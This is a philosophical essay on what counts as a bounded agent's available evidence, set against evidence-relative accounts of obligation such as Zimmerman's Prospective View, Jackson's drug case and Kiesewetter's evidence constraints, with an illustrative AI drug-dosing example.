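# What counts as available evidence for a computationally bounded agent

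## Why an evidence-relative ought needs an account of available evidence

An agent's available evidence is the evidence that bears on what the agent ought to do. The notion comes from views in ethics and decision theory on which a right choice is one that makes sense given the evidence, whatever the hidden facts. On these views, a doctor who prescribes the drug that every test favours does as she ought, even if the patient has a rare allergy that no test would have revealed. Anyone who holds such a view must explain what counts as an agent's evidence at a given time. This is fairly easy when a doctor has just read a laboratory result, but much harder when an agent could remember a relevant fact with some effort, work it out, look it up, or ask somebody, but has not yet done so.

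People are often in that position. AI systems that can recall, compute, search and ask before they act are in it too. Both are bounded agents, which means they have limited time, memory and computation, and cannot review everything they have stored or draw every conclusion that follows from it.

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as an observation, a test result or a colleague's report. An agent's body of evidence is everything that counts as its evidence at a given time. Credence is an agent's actual degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Evidential probability is how probable a claim is given a body of evidence, regardless of what anyone believes. Before an ordinary coin is tossed, for example, the evidential probability of heads is 0.5, even for a gambler whose credence in heads is 0.9. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible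 outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

### Facts, beliefs and evidence

What an agent ought to do might depend on the facts, the agent's beliefs or the agent's evidence. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, compares these three answers using an example from W.D. Ross. A man borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. On the Objective View, he ought to do what is in fact best, so he does his duty if and only if the book arrives. In 1930 Ross accepted that a borrower who packs the book carelessly has done his duty if it happens to arrive, while a careful borrower whose parcel gets lost has not. By 1939 he had adopted the Subjective View, on which the borrower ought to do what he believes is best.

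Zimmerman thinks the Subjective View was no improvement. If belief were enough to make an act right, then sincere conviction would make even the vilest act right, and a person with no opinion about what suits her situation would have no obligations in it. Conscientious inquiry into one's obligations would also be pointless, since whatever one came to believe about them would be true. His own proposal, the Prospective View, is that an agent ought to choose the option with the best prospects given her evidence. Ross did not distinguish this from the Subjective View because he took a probability to be a state of somebody's mind. For Zimmerman, a choice is reasonable because the probabilities favour it, and the probabilities depend on the evidence, not on what the agent thinks they are.

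The evidence-relative ought is what an agent ought to do given its evidence, as opposed to all the facts or its own beliefs. These three standards can give different answers in a single case. In an example from Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), drug A would in fact be best for a patient, the doctor believes that B would be, and the available evidence favours C. She ought to give A relative to the facts, B relative to her beliefs and C relative to her evidence.

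### Jackson's three drugs

Ross objected to the Objective View that a driver coming out of a side road surely ought to slow down, even if the main road happens to be empty. The objectivist G.E. Moore's answer to this sort of case was that a driver who does not slow down may well be to blame, but has done nothing wrong if the road is empty. Zimmerman thinks that a case Frank Jackson published in 1991 defeats this answer. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces the structure of Jackson's case to Donald Regan in 1980 and sets out Zimmerman's version with his numbers.

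Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Her evidence shows that drug B would partially cure him and that without any drug he would become permanently incurable. It also shows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him. A is in fact the complete cure, but on that evidence C is equally likely to be.

| Option | Possible outcomes on Jill's evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
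|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

The argument relies on Zimmerman's premise, in *Living with Uncertainty*, that a morally conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious doctor in Jill's place would give drug B. But Jill knows that one of A and C would do better than B, so on the Objective View she knows that giving B is wrong. If the premise is true and B is the conscientious choice, the Objective View is false. Moore's appeal to blame does not answer this argument, because the driver who slows down on an empty road does not know that slowing down is unnecessary, whereas Jill would have to give B while certain that she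 was acting wrongly.

Ross's Subjective View does no better, because Jill also believes that some other drug is better than B. A defender could restate the view in terms of expected value calculated from her credences. But suppose Jill has talked herself into a credence of 0.99 that A is the cure, without any new evidence. The expected value of A is then 48.5, more than the 40 for B, so on the restated view she ought to give A. Few people would want to say that wishful thinking can change what she ought to do, and the Prospective View avoids this implication.

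### The objectivist's reply

An objectivist can reject the premise about conscience and hold that giving B is a lesser wrong, which a decent doctor knowingly commits because the alternative is an even chance of killing her patient. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* defends a move of this kind for cases in which the agent is uncertain about fundamental moral questions, and Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends objectivism as a whole. Elinor Mason replies that, insofar as it is correct to say that people should sometimes do what is wrong, this is just the evidence-relative view in awkward terminology.

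Smith does not set out to defend objectivism but raises two difficulties for Zimmerman's argument. One is that the premise forbids a conscientious person to do what she believes to be wrong, yet Zimmerman allows her to do what she thinks might be wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence about moral theory makes it 0.9998 probable that the Objective View is correct. She should still give B, and the same holds at 0.99998. It is unclear why moving from near-certainty to belief should turn a conscientious choice into one that a conscientious person must not make.

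The other difficulty is a case in which a doctor, Harry, has a patient with a neurological tremor. He can prescribe treatment F, prescribe treatment G, or do nothing. At worst, the patient would lose the use of her left hand with F (a total value of −110), her right hand with G (−160), or her right foot if he does nothing (−30). Harry cannot estimate the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not maximize expected value. Smith argues that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing. If that is right, Jackson's argument works just as well against the Prospective View as against the Objective View, and it would favour a cruder rule such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. One could then build a further case against the cruder rule. Smith takes this to show that Jackson's argument is defective, and I see no easy reply.

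Zimmerman later narrowed his view, so that obligation depends only on evidence the agent has actually availed herself of. Harry has not worked out any probabilities, so on this view they cannot make it obligatory for him to prescribe F or G. *Some Critical Comments* objects that the narrower view has very troubling implications. The view does make an agent's obligations depend on how much thinking she has done. Zimmerman (2006) had already conceded that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what to do when one does not know what one ought to do.

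Saying that Jill objectively ought to give A and subjectively ought to give B does little to settle the dispute. As Fox (2019) explains in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, Jill can know both of these things and still have to decide which drug to give, and for that she needs one answer. Objectivists can also appeal to the practice of advice, since a colleague who knew that A was the cure would naturally tell Jill that she ought to give A. The argument from Jackson's case also has a limited reach. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, points out that it needs a second-best option such as B, and that there may be none on a theory on which an act simply conforms to a moral rule or does not.

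Jackson's case therefore does not refute objectivism, but an account of evidence is still needed. An objectivist who says Jill ought to give drug A can still agree that giving it would be reckless, and whether it is reckless depends on the evidence available to her. If she were holding a printed warning that identified C as the lethal drug, giving A would not be reckless.

### What "available" leaves open

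Zimmerman states the Prospective View in terms of the evidence available to the agent. In a footnote, he calls what makes evidence available to someone "a very important question" but leaves it aside, adding only that people can affect what evidence is available to them and can have obligations to do so. A driver may have had a duty to find out which road was closed. If she did not find out, she ought to choose her route by the evidence now available to her, which presupposes that one can tell what that evidence is.

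Other writers also leave it partly open what counts as available evidence. Fox describes the relevant facts as available in a sense "yet-to-be-specified", and an intuitive notion is enough for his purposes. Kiesewetter treats an agent's evidence as a set of propositions mentally available to the agent, and assumes that knowing a proposition is sufficient for having it as evidence. Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, list several candidates for what makes up an agent's perspective, including the evidence the agent has, its justified beliefs, what it knows and what it is in a position to know. They adopt knowledge to keep their presentation simple. Mason's version appeals to reasonable beliefs and reasonable probability estimates, and she accepts that an actual agent may not have access to them.

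These candidates agree about Jill only because none of the evidence at her disposal indicates which drug kills, and the description of her case mentions no further source. But an unopened journal on her desk might contain the answer. Or she might have learned the answer as a student, and would remember it if someone mentioned the right lecture. Or her notes might contain two laboratory findings that together identify the lethal drug, though she has never compared them. These additions change neither the values of the outcomes nor what Jill is thinking. But they make it unclear whether she ought to give A or B, and the Prospective View gives no verdict until someone specifies which of these things belong to her available evidence.

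The laboratory findings raise a difficulty that the journal does not, because Jill has read both findings but has not drawn the inference from them. Smith notes that some agents will lack the time, information or cognitive skill to work out which option is prospectively best, even from information immediately available to them. So listing a bounded agent's evidence is not enough to determine what the agent ought to do.

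### The dosing case

An example with an AI system makes the dependence exact. The system must recommend drug X or drug Y for a patient who already takes other medicines. X is worth 10 if it is safe with those medicines and −100 if it interacts with them. Y is worth 6 in either event. If *p* is the evidential probability of an interaction, the expected value of X is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

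At a 2% chance of interaction, X has an expected value of 7.8, and the system ought to recommend it. The two drugs have the same expected value when 10 − 110*p* = 6, where *p* is the chance of interaction, so *p* is about 3.6%. Above that point, Y is better.

Suppose now that X does interact with one of the patient's medicines. Relative to the facts, the system ought to recommend Y. Relative to its beliefs, the answer depends on its credence in an interaction, however it formed that credence. A careless credence of 0.05 gives X an expected value of 4.5, so the system ought to recommend Y, but for no good reason. Relative to the evidence, the answer depends on whether the fact that the drugs interact is part of the system's evidence. If it is, the system ought to recommend Y. If it isn't, and the rest of the evidence makes an interaction 2% probable, the system ought to recommend X, the drug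 that will harm the patient.

Evidence much weaker than the fact itself can have the same effect. Suppose a single case report is twice as likely to exist if the drugs interact as if they don't. Adding it to the evidence raises the probability of an interaction from 2% to about 3.9%, which is past the threshold.

The decisive fact might be in at least four places. It might be in the weights of the system's language model, the numerical parameters adjusted by training, so that a direct question would bring it out even though nothing in the present conversation has. It might be in a drug database, where one search would find it. It might follow from the model's context, which is the text it is processing now, including instructions, documents and tool results. For example, one document might list an enzyme that X blocks, and another might show that the patient's body needs that enzyme to clear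 the blood thinner, but the system has not connected the two. Or the fact might be with another instance, a second running copy of the model with its own context, which processed the warning an hour ago and did not pass it on.

In each of these places, the system could reach the fact by taking a further step, but has not taken it. Whether it ought to recommend X or Y then depends on what is in its body of evidence, and on how much of what follows from that evidence we may credit it with drawing before it has done the reasoning. It also depends on whether the evidence supports a single probability of an interaction or a range with 3.6% somewhere in the middle.

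## What it is to have a piece of evidence

A fact can be good evidence for a claim even if a particular person does not have that evidence. Beddor, in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, gives the example of a tree with 52 rings. The rings are excellent evidence that the tree is 52 years old, but they do not justify Clara in believing this if she has never examined the tree or heard about it. Philosophers say that Clara does not possess the evidence, and they disagree about what possession requires. The disagreement matters most for facts that an agent has learned but is not using, such as the fact that Jill attended a certain lecture as a student, which she would remember only if someone mentioned it.

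Most accounts of what it is to have evidence come from work on evidentialism, a theory that Feldman and Conee defended in *Evidentialism* (1985). The theory says that a person is justified in taking whichever attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) fits the evidence the person has. Evidentialism is about belief, not action, but the two are connected. If Jill's evidence justified her in believing that C was the lethal drug, she could no longer treat A as having an even chance of killing John.

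Evidentialists usually add that knowledge requires justified belief. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, uses this claim to test accounts of evidence possession. If an account implies that people have no evidence for things they plainly know, either the account or evidentialism is wrong.

### The narrow view and the wide view

Richard Feldman proposed the most restrictive account in 1988. He began with a person's total possible evidence, which is all the information stored in their mind, including beliefs and experiences they are not thinking about. The person possesses only the part that is both accessible and epistemically acceptable. (Feldman's word for "accessible" is "available", which has a wider use in debates about what an agent ought to do.) He said little about acceptability, but argued that an item is accessible only if the person is currently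 thinking of it.

People know many things they are not thinking about, which is a problem for the narrow view. Perrine knows that he lives in China and that he is over 18, even during a dreamless sleep. But on the narrow view a dreamless sleeper has no evidence for either claim, so by the evidentialist's own principles his beliefs are unjustified and do not amount to knowledge. Much the same happens when he is awake and busy with something else, so the narrow view implies that most of the time he does not know most of what he seems to know.

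Feldman could reply that "knows" has two senses, and that a sleeper knows these things in a dispositional sense. Perrine answers that if dispositional knowledge is not really knowledge, the reply only labels the problem without solving it. If it is knowledge, then some knowledge consists of unjustified beliefs, which evidentialists deny. He adds that ordinary speakers do not seem to use two senses, since they do not withdraw the claim that someone knew something when they learn that the person was thinking about something else. According to Perrine, Feldman was inclined to accept the sceptical result.

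On the narrow view, being distracted can also change what an agent ought to do, which is hardly better than letting wishful thinking change it. Suppose Jill has read a warning that C is the lethal drug. While she thinks about the warning, she ought to give A, which is now certain to cure John and is worth 50. If the telephone rings and she stops thinking about the warning, she ought to give B, which is worth 40.

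On the wide view, at the other extreme, a person possesses all the information they have stored. Kevin McCain, following Feldman, rejects this view because of a case that Perrine calls Deep Memory. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a stored memory that it was raining on the third of March when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and psychological therapy, and she has had neither. If storing information were enough to possess it, Sara would now be justified in believing that it rained that day, which McCain finds implausible.

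Deep Memory is at least as persuasive when something depends on the answer. If Sara had to bet this afternoon on whether it rained that day, then on the wide view the memory would be part of her evidence and would favour betting on rain. Yet nothing she could do before the bet would help her see this. But the case is extreme. It shows that an item can be too hard to reach to count as evidence, but it doesn't show where the limit lies, and most forgotten lectures are far easier to recover than Sara's memory.

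### What the agent would or could bring to mind

In 2014 McCain proposed a moderate view between these two. He treats possession as a relation between a person, a piece of evidence and a question, since people have evidence for or against particular claims. A person has *p* as evidence relevant to *q* if and only if the person is aware of *p*, or is disposed to bring *p* to mind when reflecting on whether *q* is true. On this view, Perrine's belief that he lives in China stays justified when he thinks about something else, because he would recall the supporting facts if he considered the matter. Sara's memory of the rain does not count as evidence she has, because she would not recall it when considering the relevant question.

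Since possession depends on the question, a memory can be evidence for one claim but not another. Jill might recall the lecture when a friend asks what the professor was like, but not when she is choosing between drugs A and C. On the moderate view, the lecture is then part of her evidence about the professor but not about the drugs.

Perrine objects to the moderate view with the imaginary case of Ray, a racist who is also a leading researcher on child development. In the story, Ray's published studies conclusively support the claim that children of a certain race develop some skills more slowly than others. He remembers the studies and could summarize them if asked, but when he reflects on why he believes the claim, he almost always thinks of his racist reasons. On the moderate view, the studies are therefore not part of his evidence for the claim. Perrine finds this very counterintuitive,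 since a court could properly call Ray as an expert witness because of what he remembers. Ray's belief may still be unjustified because bad reasons sustain it, but Perrine argues only that he has the good evidence.

The objection is stronger when the neglected evidence points the other way. A doctor may have studied a drug's side effects but be so enthusiastic about the drug that they don't come to mind. On the moderate view, she has no evidence of them, so she might be doing what she ought to do when she prescribes it. It seems wrong that a bad habit of thought should excuse her.

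An obvious repair is to replace the disposition with an ability. On the ability view, a person has *p* as evidence relevant to *q* if and only if the person is currently aware of *p* or is able to bring *p* to mind while reflecting on whether *q* is true. This change makes Ray's studies part of his evidence and still excludes Sara's memory from hers.

But the ability view fails for people who cannot reflect. Perrine describes Hal, whose mental disabilities leave him with an attention span too short to follow a line of thought. Hal has often visited his sister in Nashville, and whenever someone asks where she lives, he remembers the visits and answers correctly. When he is thinking about something else, the ability view implies that these memories are not evidence for him, because he cannot reflect on the question by himself. It would follow that he does not know where his sister lives, although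 he plainly does. Small children and animals raise the same difficulty.

Perrine therefore considers a weaker condition, which requires only that the person could bring *p* to mind if something directed their attention to *q*. This gives the expected answers about Ray, Hal and Sara. Perrine rejects it too, because of what he calls evidentially isolated basic beliefs. These amount to knowledge, but no other belief or mental state of the person supports them. Emmett, an expert birdwatcher, sees a male goldfinch in mountains where the species is not known to live, comes to believe he saw one, and takes a nap. His visual experience is over, and he may have stored nothing else that supports the belief. If so, he has no evidence for it, and evidentialists must deny that he knows what he saw.

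Emmett's case is a serious problem for evidentialism, but a smaller one for an account of the evidence that bears on action. If Emmett wakes and has to decide whether to report a rare sighting, he can bring to mind that he saw a goldfinch and decide on that basis. But he has nothing further to support the belief.

Jill's lecture is a harder case. If someone directed her attention to the question of which drug kills, she would be able to remember the lecture if the person also mentioned it, but perhaps not otherwise. None of the definitions specifies whether "able" covers recall at the first attempt, recall after ten minutes of effort, or recall with a hint that she could not have supplied herself.

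### The problem of stored beliefs

An account that relies on dispositions must also explain how something that has not yet come to mind can justify a belief now. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) calls the general difficulty the problem of stored beliefs. At any moment most of a person's beliefs are inactive, and many of them seem justified, but it is not obvious what justifies them.

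Frise discusses a case that Alvin Goldman used to raise the problem. Ten years ago Ichabod formed a belief on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all of that evidence and acquired no more, but he still affirms the belief without hesitation whenever he thinks about it. At noon today he is not thinking about it. Goldman finds it intuitive that the belief is justified even then. He argues that internalists, who hold that a person's mental life alone determines what the person is justified in believing, cannot explain why.

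Earl Conee and Feldman answer that Ichabod is disposed to recollect the proposition, that is, to bring it to mind as something he knows. The disposition is part of his mental life, and they think it justifies the belief even while he is not exercising it. McCain gives the same answer to a similar objection from Andrew Moon, and Perrine considers it as a possible reply in the case of Emmett's nap.

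Goldman had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. In his example, a train passenger has woken from a nap but has not opened his eyes. If he opened them, he would have experiences that justified detailed beliefs about the landscape outside. So he has a disposition to acquire the evidence, which he could easily exercise, but he is surely not justified in holding those beliefs with his eyes shut. Goldman concludes that a disposition to generate evidence is not enough.

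The natural response is to count only dispositions that draw on what the person has already stored. Frise notes that philosophers who analyse belief itself in terms of dispositions exclude dispositions that involve acquiring new information through the senses. With that restriction, Ichabod keeps his justification and the passenger gets none. The passenger's case also shows that accessibility cannot replace storage in an account of possession, because the passenger can learn about the landscape in a second, much faster than most people can remember an old lecture, and still does not possess the information.

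Perrine raises a different objection, which the restriction does not answer. A disposition to recall something is not yet a representation of anything, just as a disposition to yell is not a sound. If Emmett would acquire evidence by reflecting, he does not have it until he reflects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* lists further objections. Matthew McGrath argues that if such dispositions justified beliefs, people would have justification in some cases of forgetting where they intuitively have none. Thomas Kelly argues that remembering is what matters, and that it does not always involve a disposition to recollect.

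Frise's own solution begins with the widely held view in psychology that memory constructs what people recall. The mind reduces incoming information to its gist and merges it with what is already there, and what a person later recalls depends partly on the cue. For example, people who have studied a list of related words often falsely recall that it included the word for their common theme. The accounts of possession mostly assume instead that memory stores an item and later returns it. Frise concludes that if a belief requires a stored representation with matching content, there are no stored beliefs to justify. If a belief is instead a set of dispositions, the right set can make it justified.

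The first of these conclusions goes well beyond the experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the evidence that memory is constructive is clearest for memories of events, and Frise allows that well-memorized facts may persist unchanged. A standard dose that a doctor has memorized could be such a fact. The findings do support McCain's decision to tie possession to a question, since what a person can recall depends on what prompts the recall. Similarly, a language model may produce a fact in answer to one question but not another.

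### Evidence as knowledge

Timothy Williamson's thesis, often written E=K, is that an agent has *p* as evidence if and only if it knows *p*. His account mentions neither storage nor recall. Sleepers and Hal keep their evidence on this view because they still know things. The thesis's implications for Sara are less clear, because they depend on whether a person can still know something that would take her years of therapy to recall.

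Emmett's case is no longer a problem either. As Beddor explains, a claim has probability 1 given any evidence that entails it. What Emmett knows is part of his evidence and entails itself, so his evidence fully supports it.

One case suggests that possessing a reason, like knowing, takes more than true belief. *Possessing Reasons* (Silva 2020) discusses Clayton Littlejohn's example of Agnes, who is in a machine that feeds her illusory experiences. She seems to see her brother graduating, and by coincidence he is graduating at that moment. Her belief is true, but she is too cut off from the fact for it to guide her, and Littlejohn denies that she has that fact as a reason.

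Silva also describes a case in which requiring knowledge seems too demanding. A dinner guest absorbed in conversation is looking at a carpet of coloured squares. Two shades of blue are in plain view, but she forms no belief that the carpet has two shades of blue, and so does not know it. The fact still seems available to her. Errol Lord and Ram Neta therefore require only that the agent be in a position to know the fact.

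E=K may also be circular for an evidentialist. Beddor points out that evidentialists explain justification by evidence, so they cannot explain evidence by knowledge if knowledge depends on justification. Williamson avoids this by denying that knowledge can be analyzed. Anyone who only needs to know which facts Jill should take into account can leave this question open.

Illusions pose a harder problem. In *What does it take to 'have' a reason?*, Schroeder (2009) imagines two people with identical pasts in very similar surroundings. One sees something green, while the other has a vivid hallucination of something green for the first time in her life. Only the first can know that there is something green in front of her. On Schroeder's reading of E=K, only the first is justified in believing it, although neither could tell the difference. He finds this extremely unintuitive.

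A defender of E=K can say that the second person still knows that something looks green to her, which makes it probable that something is green. This is usually enough for making decisions, but not always. Suppose the system in the dosing case consults a database, and there is a 4% chance of an interaction even when an entry reports none. If the entry is true and the system thereby knows that X is safe, the expected value of X is 10. If the entry is false, the system knows only what the entry reports, and the expected value of X is 5.6, just below the 6 for Y. So the system ought to recommend X in the first situation and Y in the second, although it cannot tell the two situations apart. The example assumes that a database this fallible can provide knowledge.

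### Schroeder's attack on "having"

On both E=K and Feldman's view, having evidence requires that there be some evidence and that the agent stand in a further relation to it, which the two accounts describe differently. Schroeder (2008), in *Having reasons*, calls this the Factoring Account and argues that it is false. An opera ticket would be a ticket whoever owned it, but no one is a golf partner before becoming someone's golf partner. Schroeder thinks that having a reason is more like having a golf partner, and he conjectures that the same is true of having evidence.

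Schroeder's argument starts with two men who like dancing. There will be dancing at tonight's party, and Freddie knows this but Ronnie does not. It is natural to say that there is the same reason for both to go, but that only Freddie has it. Schroeder then turns to a case from Bernard Williams. Bernie has asked for a gin and tonic and believes he is holding one, but the glass contains gasoline. He seems to have a reason to take a sip, since we would think it strange if he didn't.

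On the Factoring Account, something must be both a reason for Bernie to sip and a reason he possesses, but Schroeder finds nothing that is both. The reason can't be that the glass contains gin and tonic, because it doesn't. It also can't be the fact that Bernie believes it does, since a well-informed adviser would not count that in favour of drinking gasoline. Moreover, Bernie need not have noticed that he has this belief, whereas Freddie must be aware of the dancing to have it as a reason. Naming the belief itself as the reason amounts to naming the fact that he has it.

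Schroeder concludes that objective and subjective evidence involve two different relations. Objective evidence must be true, though nobody needs to be aware of it, while subjective evidence can be false but must be within the person's grasp. If Max looks to you as though he is smiling, you have subjective evidence that he is happy, even if he is not smiling.

This argument is weaker for evidence than for reasons to act. Bernie knows that he asked his hostess for a gin and tonic and that she gave him a glass. Both are true, and they are evidence that the glass contains gin and tonic, so the Factoring Account can explain why it is reasonable for him to sip. It has more difficulty with direct perception, where it would have to appeal to facts about how things seem. Schroeder doubts that this is a good account of perceptual evidence.

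If subjective evidence can be false, groundless beliefs might also count as evidence. Beddor describes Clarence, who believes for no good reason that he will be president one day. If believing something were enough to have it as evidence, Clarence's evidence would entail that he will be president, and his belief would support itself. Feldman added the acceptability condition to exclude such beliefs. Schroeder prefers to count them as evidence, along with false perceptual experiences, and to argue that they never carry any weight. Someone whose belief is unjustified has conclusive reason not to hold it, and therefore conclusive reason not to rely on it in reasoning, so it cannot help to justify anything else.

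In support, he argues that people easily mistake weak evidence for no evidence. You see Tom leave the library and take a book out from under his shirt, but you know he has an identical twin. Many philosophers think you have no evidence that Tom stole the book. But if you learned that he was one of identical triplets, you would have even less evidence, so you must have had some before.

Beddor notes that Schroeder has not given a detailed theory of how evidence loses its force. On either treatment, Jill's groundless confidence that A is the cure would not change what she ought to do. Schroeder says the two-relation view still needs an account of what it is for something to be within a person's grasp, so it does not settle whether Jill has the forgotten lecture as evidence.

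The philosopher James Joyce has raised the possibility that possessing evidence comes in degrees. Jill could then have the lecture as evidence to a lesser extent than the test results in front of her. Beddor worries that someone would have to explain what determines the degree. The main accounts instead treat possession as all or nothing, and they disagree about what it requires.

| Account | Must the agent have the item stored? | Must the agent have access to it? | How easily? |
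|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's narrow view | Yes, counting current experiences as stored | Yes | The agent is already thinking of it |
| Wide view | Yes | No | Any difficulty is allowed |
| McCain's moderate view | Yes, unless the agent is currently aware of it | Yes | It tends to come to mind when the agent considers the question |
| Ability view | Yes, unless the agent is currently aware of it | Yes | The agent can recall it by reflecting unaided |
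| Ability once attention is directed | Yes, unless the agent is currently aware of it | Yes | The agent can recall it once something raises the question |
| Williamson's E=K | Only if knowing it requires this | Only if knowing it requires this | The thesis sets no separate standard |
| Schroeder's low bar | The agent must believe it or perceive it as true, even if it is false | Yes, in the sense that it is within the agent's grasp | Believing or perceiving it is enough |

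## Evidence at the moment of acting and evidence the agent could reach first

On the position-to-know view, an agent's available evidence includes every fact the agent is in a position to know, whether or not it has formed a belief about it. The dinner guest who never noticed the two shades of blue in the carpet could have known about them by paying attention, so they are part of the guest's available evidence. In *Things That Make Things Reasonable*, Gibbons counts knowing, believing, and being in a position to know that you are out of milk as facts about your perspective, but not the mere fact that you are out of milk. Lord (2013) holds that a person possesses a reason if she is in a position to know it and has a suitable disposition. Way, in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, explains that for Lord such reasons determine what we ought to do, without qualification.

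The view is attractive because it doesn't let a doctor's enthusiasm remove a drug's side effects from her evidence. If she has studied them, she is still in a position to know about them, even when she is too enthusiastic to think of them. But it is unclear how much "in a position to know" covers. Whether Jill is in a position to know what the unopened journal on her desk reports depends on whether opening it counts as a step she can take. *Epistemic cans* argues that an informative account of what someone is in a position to know, valid in every context, is no more likely than such an account of what someone is in a position to do. A trained pianist with no piano in the house, for example, is in a position to play tonight in one sense but not in another.

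### Facts the agent could know but will not

The position-to-know view faces three objections. The first is that an agent might do everything it ought to do and still not learn the fact. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, imagines Jill on the evening before she has to treat John. Her evidence strongly supports searching the library's medical journals, which contain nothing useful. A former colleague discovered the answer a few days ago and would tell her if she called, but Jill has no idea. If the colleague's discovery counted as available evidence, Jill ought to give John treatment A tomorrow. Yet if she does what her evidence supports at every step, she will never be able to give A responsibly. Kiesewetter uses the case against the idea that an agent's obligations depend on the best evidence it could obtain. The case works equally well against any reading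 of "in a position to know" that includes what one could learn from a phone call. A reading limited to what Jill can know without seeking new evidence would avoid the objection.

Another objection is that an agent cannot come to believe everything it is in a position to know. In the dosing case, suppose one file names the enzyme X blocks, another records the patient's need for that enzyme, and the system has time to open only one. Either file alone leaves the chance of an interaction at 2%, but together they establish that there is one. The system is in a position to know what each file contains, so on the position-to-know view its evidence includes both facts and it ought to recommend Y. But whichever file it opens, the evidence it ends up with will favour X.

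A defender could reply that facts count only if the agent could learn them together. That leaves two possible bodies of evidence, one for each file, and the defender must choose between them. The natural choice is the evidence the system would have after opening the file it ought to open, which is close to what Kiesewetter proposes.

The remaining objection is that learning something takes time. Jill might find the answer in the journal in five minutes. If she has to choose within one minute, she cannot use the journal, and giving A without having read it would be reckless.

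### Reasons to act now and reasons to act later

Kiesewetter's own proposal separates the time at which a reason exists from the time of the action it supports. If you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, you have a reason from Monday onwards not to book a trip for Friday, for instance. Kiesewetter therefore states two conditions.

*Synchronic evidence constraint:* a fact is a reason for an agent to do something now only if the agent's evidence now includes that fact.

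Under the *general evidence constraint*, a fact is a reason at *t*₁ for an agent to do something at *t*₂ only if the agent's evidence at *t*₂ would include that fact were the agent to do everything it had decisive reason to do from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

Decisive reasons are those that settle what the agent ought to do. A fact that passes the test may still not be a reason, and if it is one, other reasons may outweigh it. Kiesewetter adds that an agent's present reasons for a later action match the reasons it would have at that later time if it had done as it ought until then. He supports this by arguing that an agent must be able to comply with one decisive reason without guaranteeing that it will violate another.

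The general constraint refers to the evidence the agent *would* have because using the evidence it *will* have gives the wrong result. If what Jill ought to do tomorrow depended on whatever evidence she happened to have by then, reading all night would be no better a way to find out what she ought to do than going to bed. Kiesewetter observes that destroying some of her evidence might even help her reach a clear answer.

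On the general constraint, her reading makes sense as an attempt to find out. Suppose her evidence this evening supports looking further, and if she did, she would learn by tomorrow afternoon that A is the cure. Then it is already true this evening that she ought to give A tomorrow afternoon, although her current evidence favours B. If she goes to bed instead and wakes too late for any search to succeed, it becomes true that she ought to give B. Kiesewetter compares this change to the way "she has a new haircut" can be true today and false in two months.

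### Advice from someone who knows more

We can now answer the objectivist's appeal to advice. Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack what to give, and Jack, who knows that A is the cure, tells her "You ought to give A". At that moment her evidence favours B, so Jack's answer is false if only her present evidence counts.

Zimmerman originally replied that Jack may be justified in giving this advice even so. Kiesewetter finds this unsatisfying, because Jill would take the answer to be correct, not a justified lie. Nor does it help to say that Jack is talking about what Jill ought to do given his evidence while she is asking about hers, because he would then be talking past her. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane point out that the two can disagree. If Jill has already concluded that she ought to give B, Jack can tell her that she is mistaken, and she can take it back. Neither remark would make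 sense if they meant different things by "ought".

The general constraint allows Jack's answer to be literally true. Jill is asking about a future choice, and by the time she makes it, her evidence will include what Jack has told her. Normally Jack doesn't need to think about this. He can conclude directly from the fact that A is the cure that she ought to give it, taking for granted that she will hear and believe him.

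Kolodny and MacFarlane object that Jack may know his advice to Jill will fail. Kiesewetter answers that what Jill ought to do depends on why it fails. If Jack is out of earshot, or if she hears him but has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give B. If her distrust is unjustified, she ought to give A, because she would believe him if she used her rational capacities properly. These verdicts are plausible. In the first two cases, she would still be taking an unacceptable risk with John's life if she gave A.

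The account is harder to defend when Jack knows the answer and refuses to share it. Jill then ought to give B, and Jack could truthfully tell her so. Kiesewetter accepts this but argues that the remark would still be objectionable, because it would falsely suggest that Jack had relied on the best information he could make available to her. Kiesewetter also concedes that sharing the information does not, strictly speaking, help Jill find a true answer to her question, since a different answer would have been true if Jack had kept quiet. It helps her because she cares about John's recovery, and better information serves that aim. An objectivist can fairly say that this gives up part of the ordinary view of advice, in which Jack helps Jill discover something that was already true. But the alternative Zimmerman first offered departs further from that view, since it implies that the best advice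 Jack could give is false.

In 2014 Zimmerman proposed a different treatment, which Kiesewetter sets out and criticizes. Jill could be asking what obligation she has now about the later choice, or what obligation she will have when the time comes. Zimmerman rejects both readings. Against the second, he considers a case in which Jill can give A only if Jack lets her, and he is determined not to. Since nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, she will be obliged to give B, but it still seems wrong for Jack to advise B. Zimmerman takes her to be asking what she would be obliged to do at the later time if both she and Jack did as they ought until then. On that reading, Jack can truthfully answer that she ought to give A.

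Kiesewetter objects that this brings back the problem Jackson's case made for the Objective View. Suppose Jill asks Jack which drug is the cure, and he just shrugs. She knows that if both of them did as they ought, he would tell her, and she would then be obliged to give either A or C. So on Zimmerman's reading she can tell that giving B is wrong. A conscientious doctor would still give B, and this is the same kind of mismatch that Zimmerman uses to refute the objectivist.

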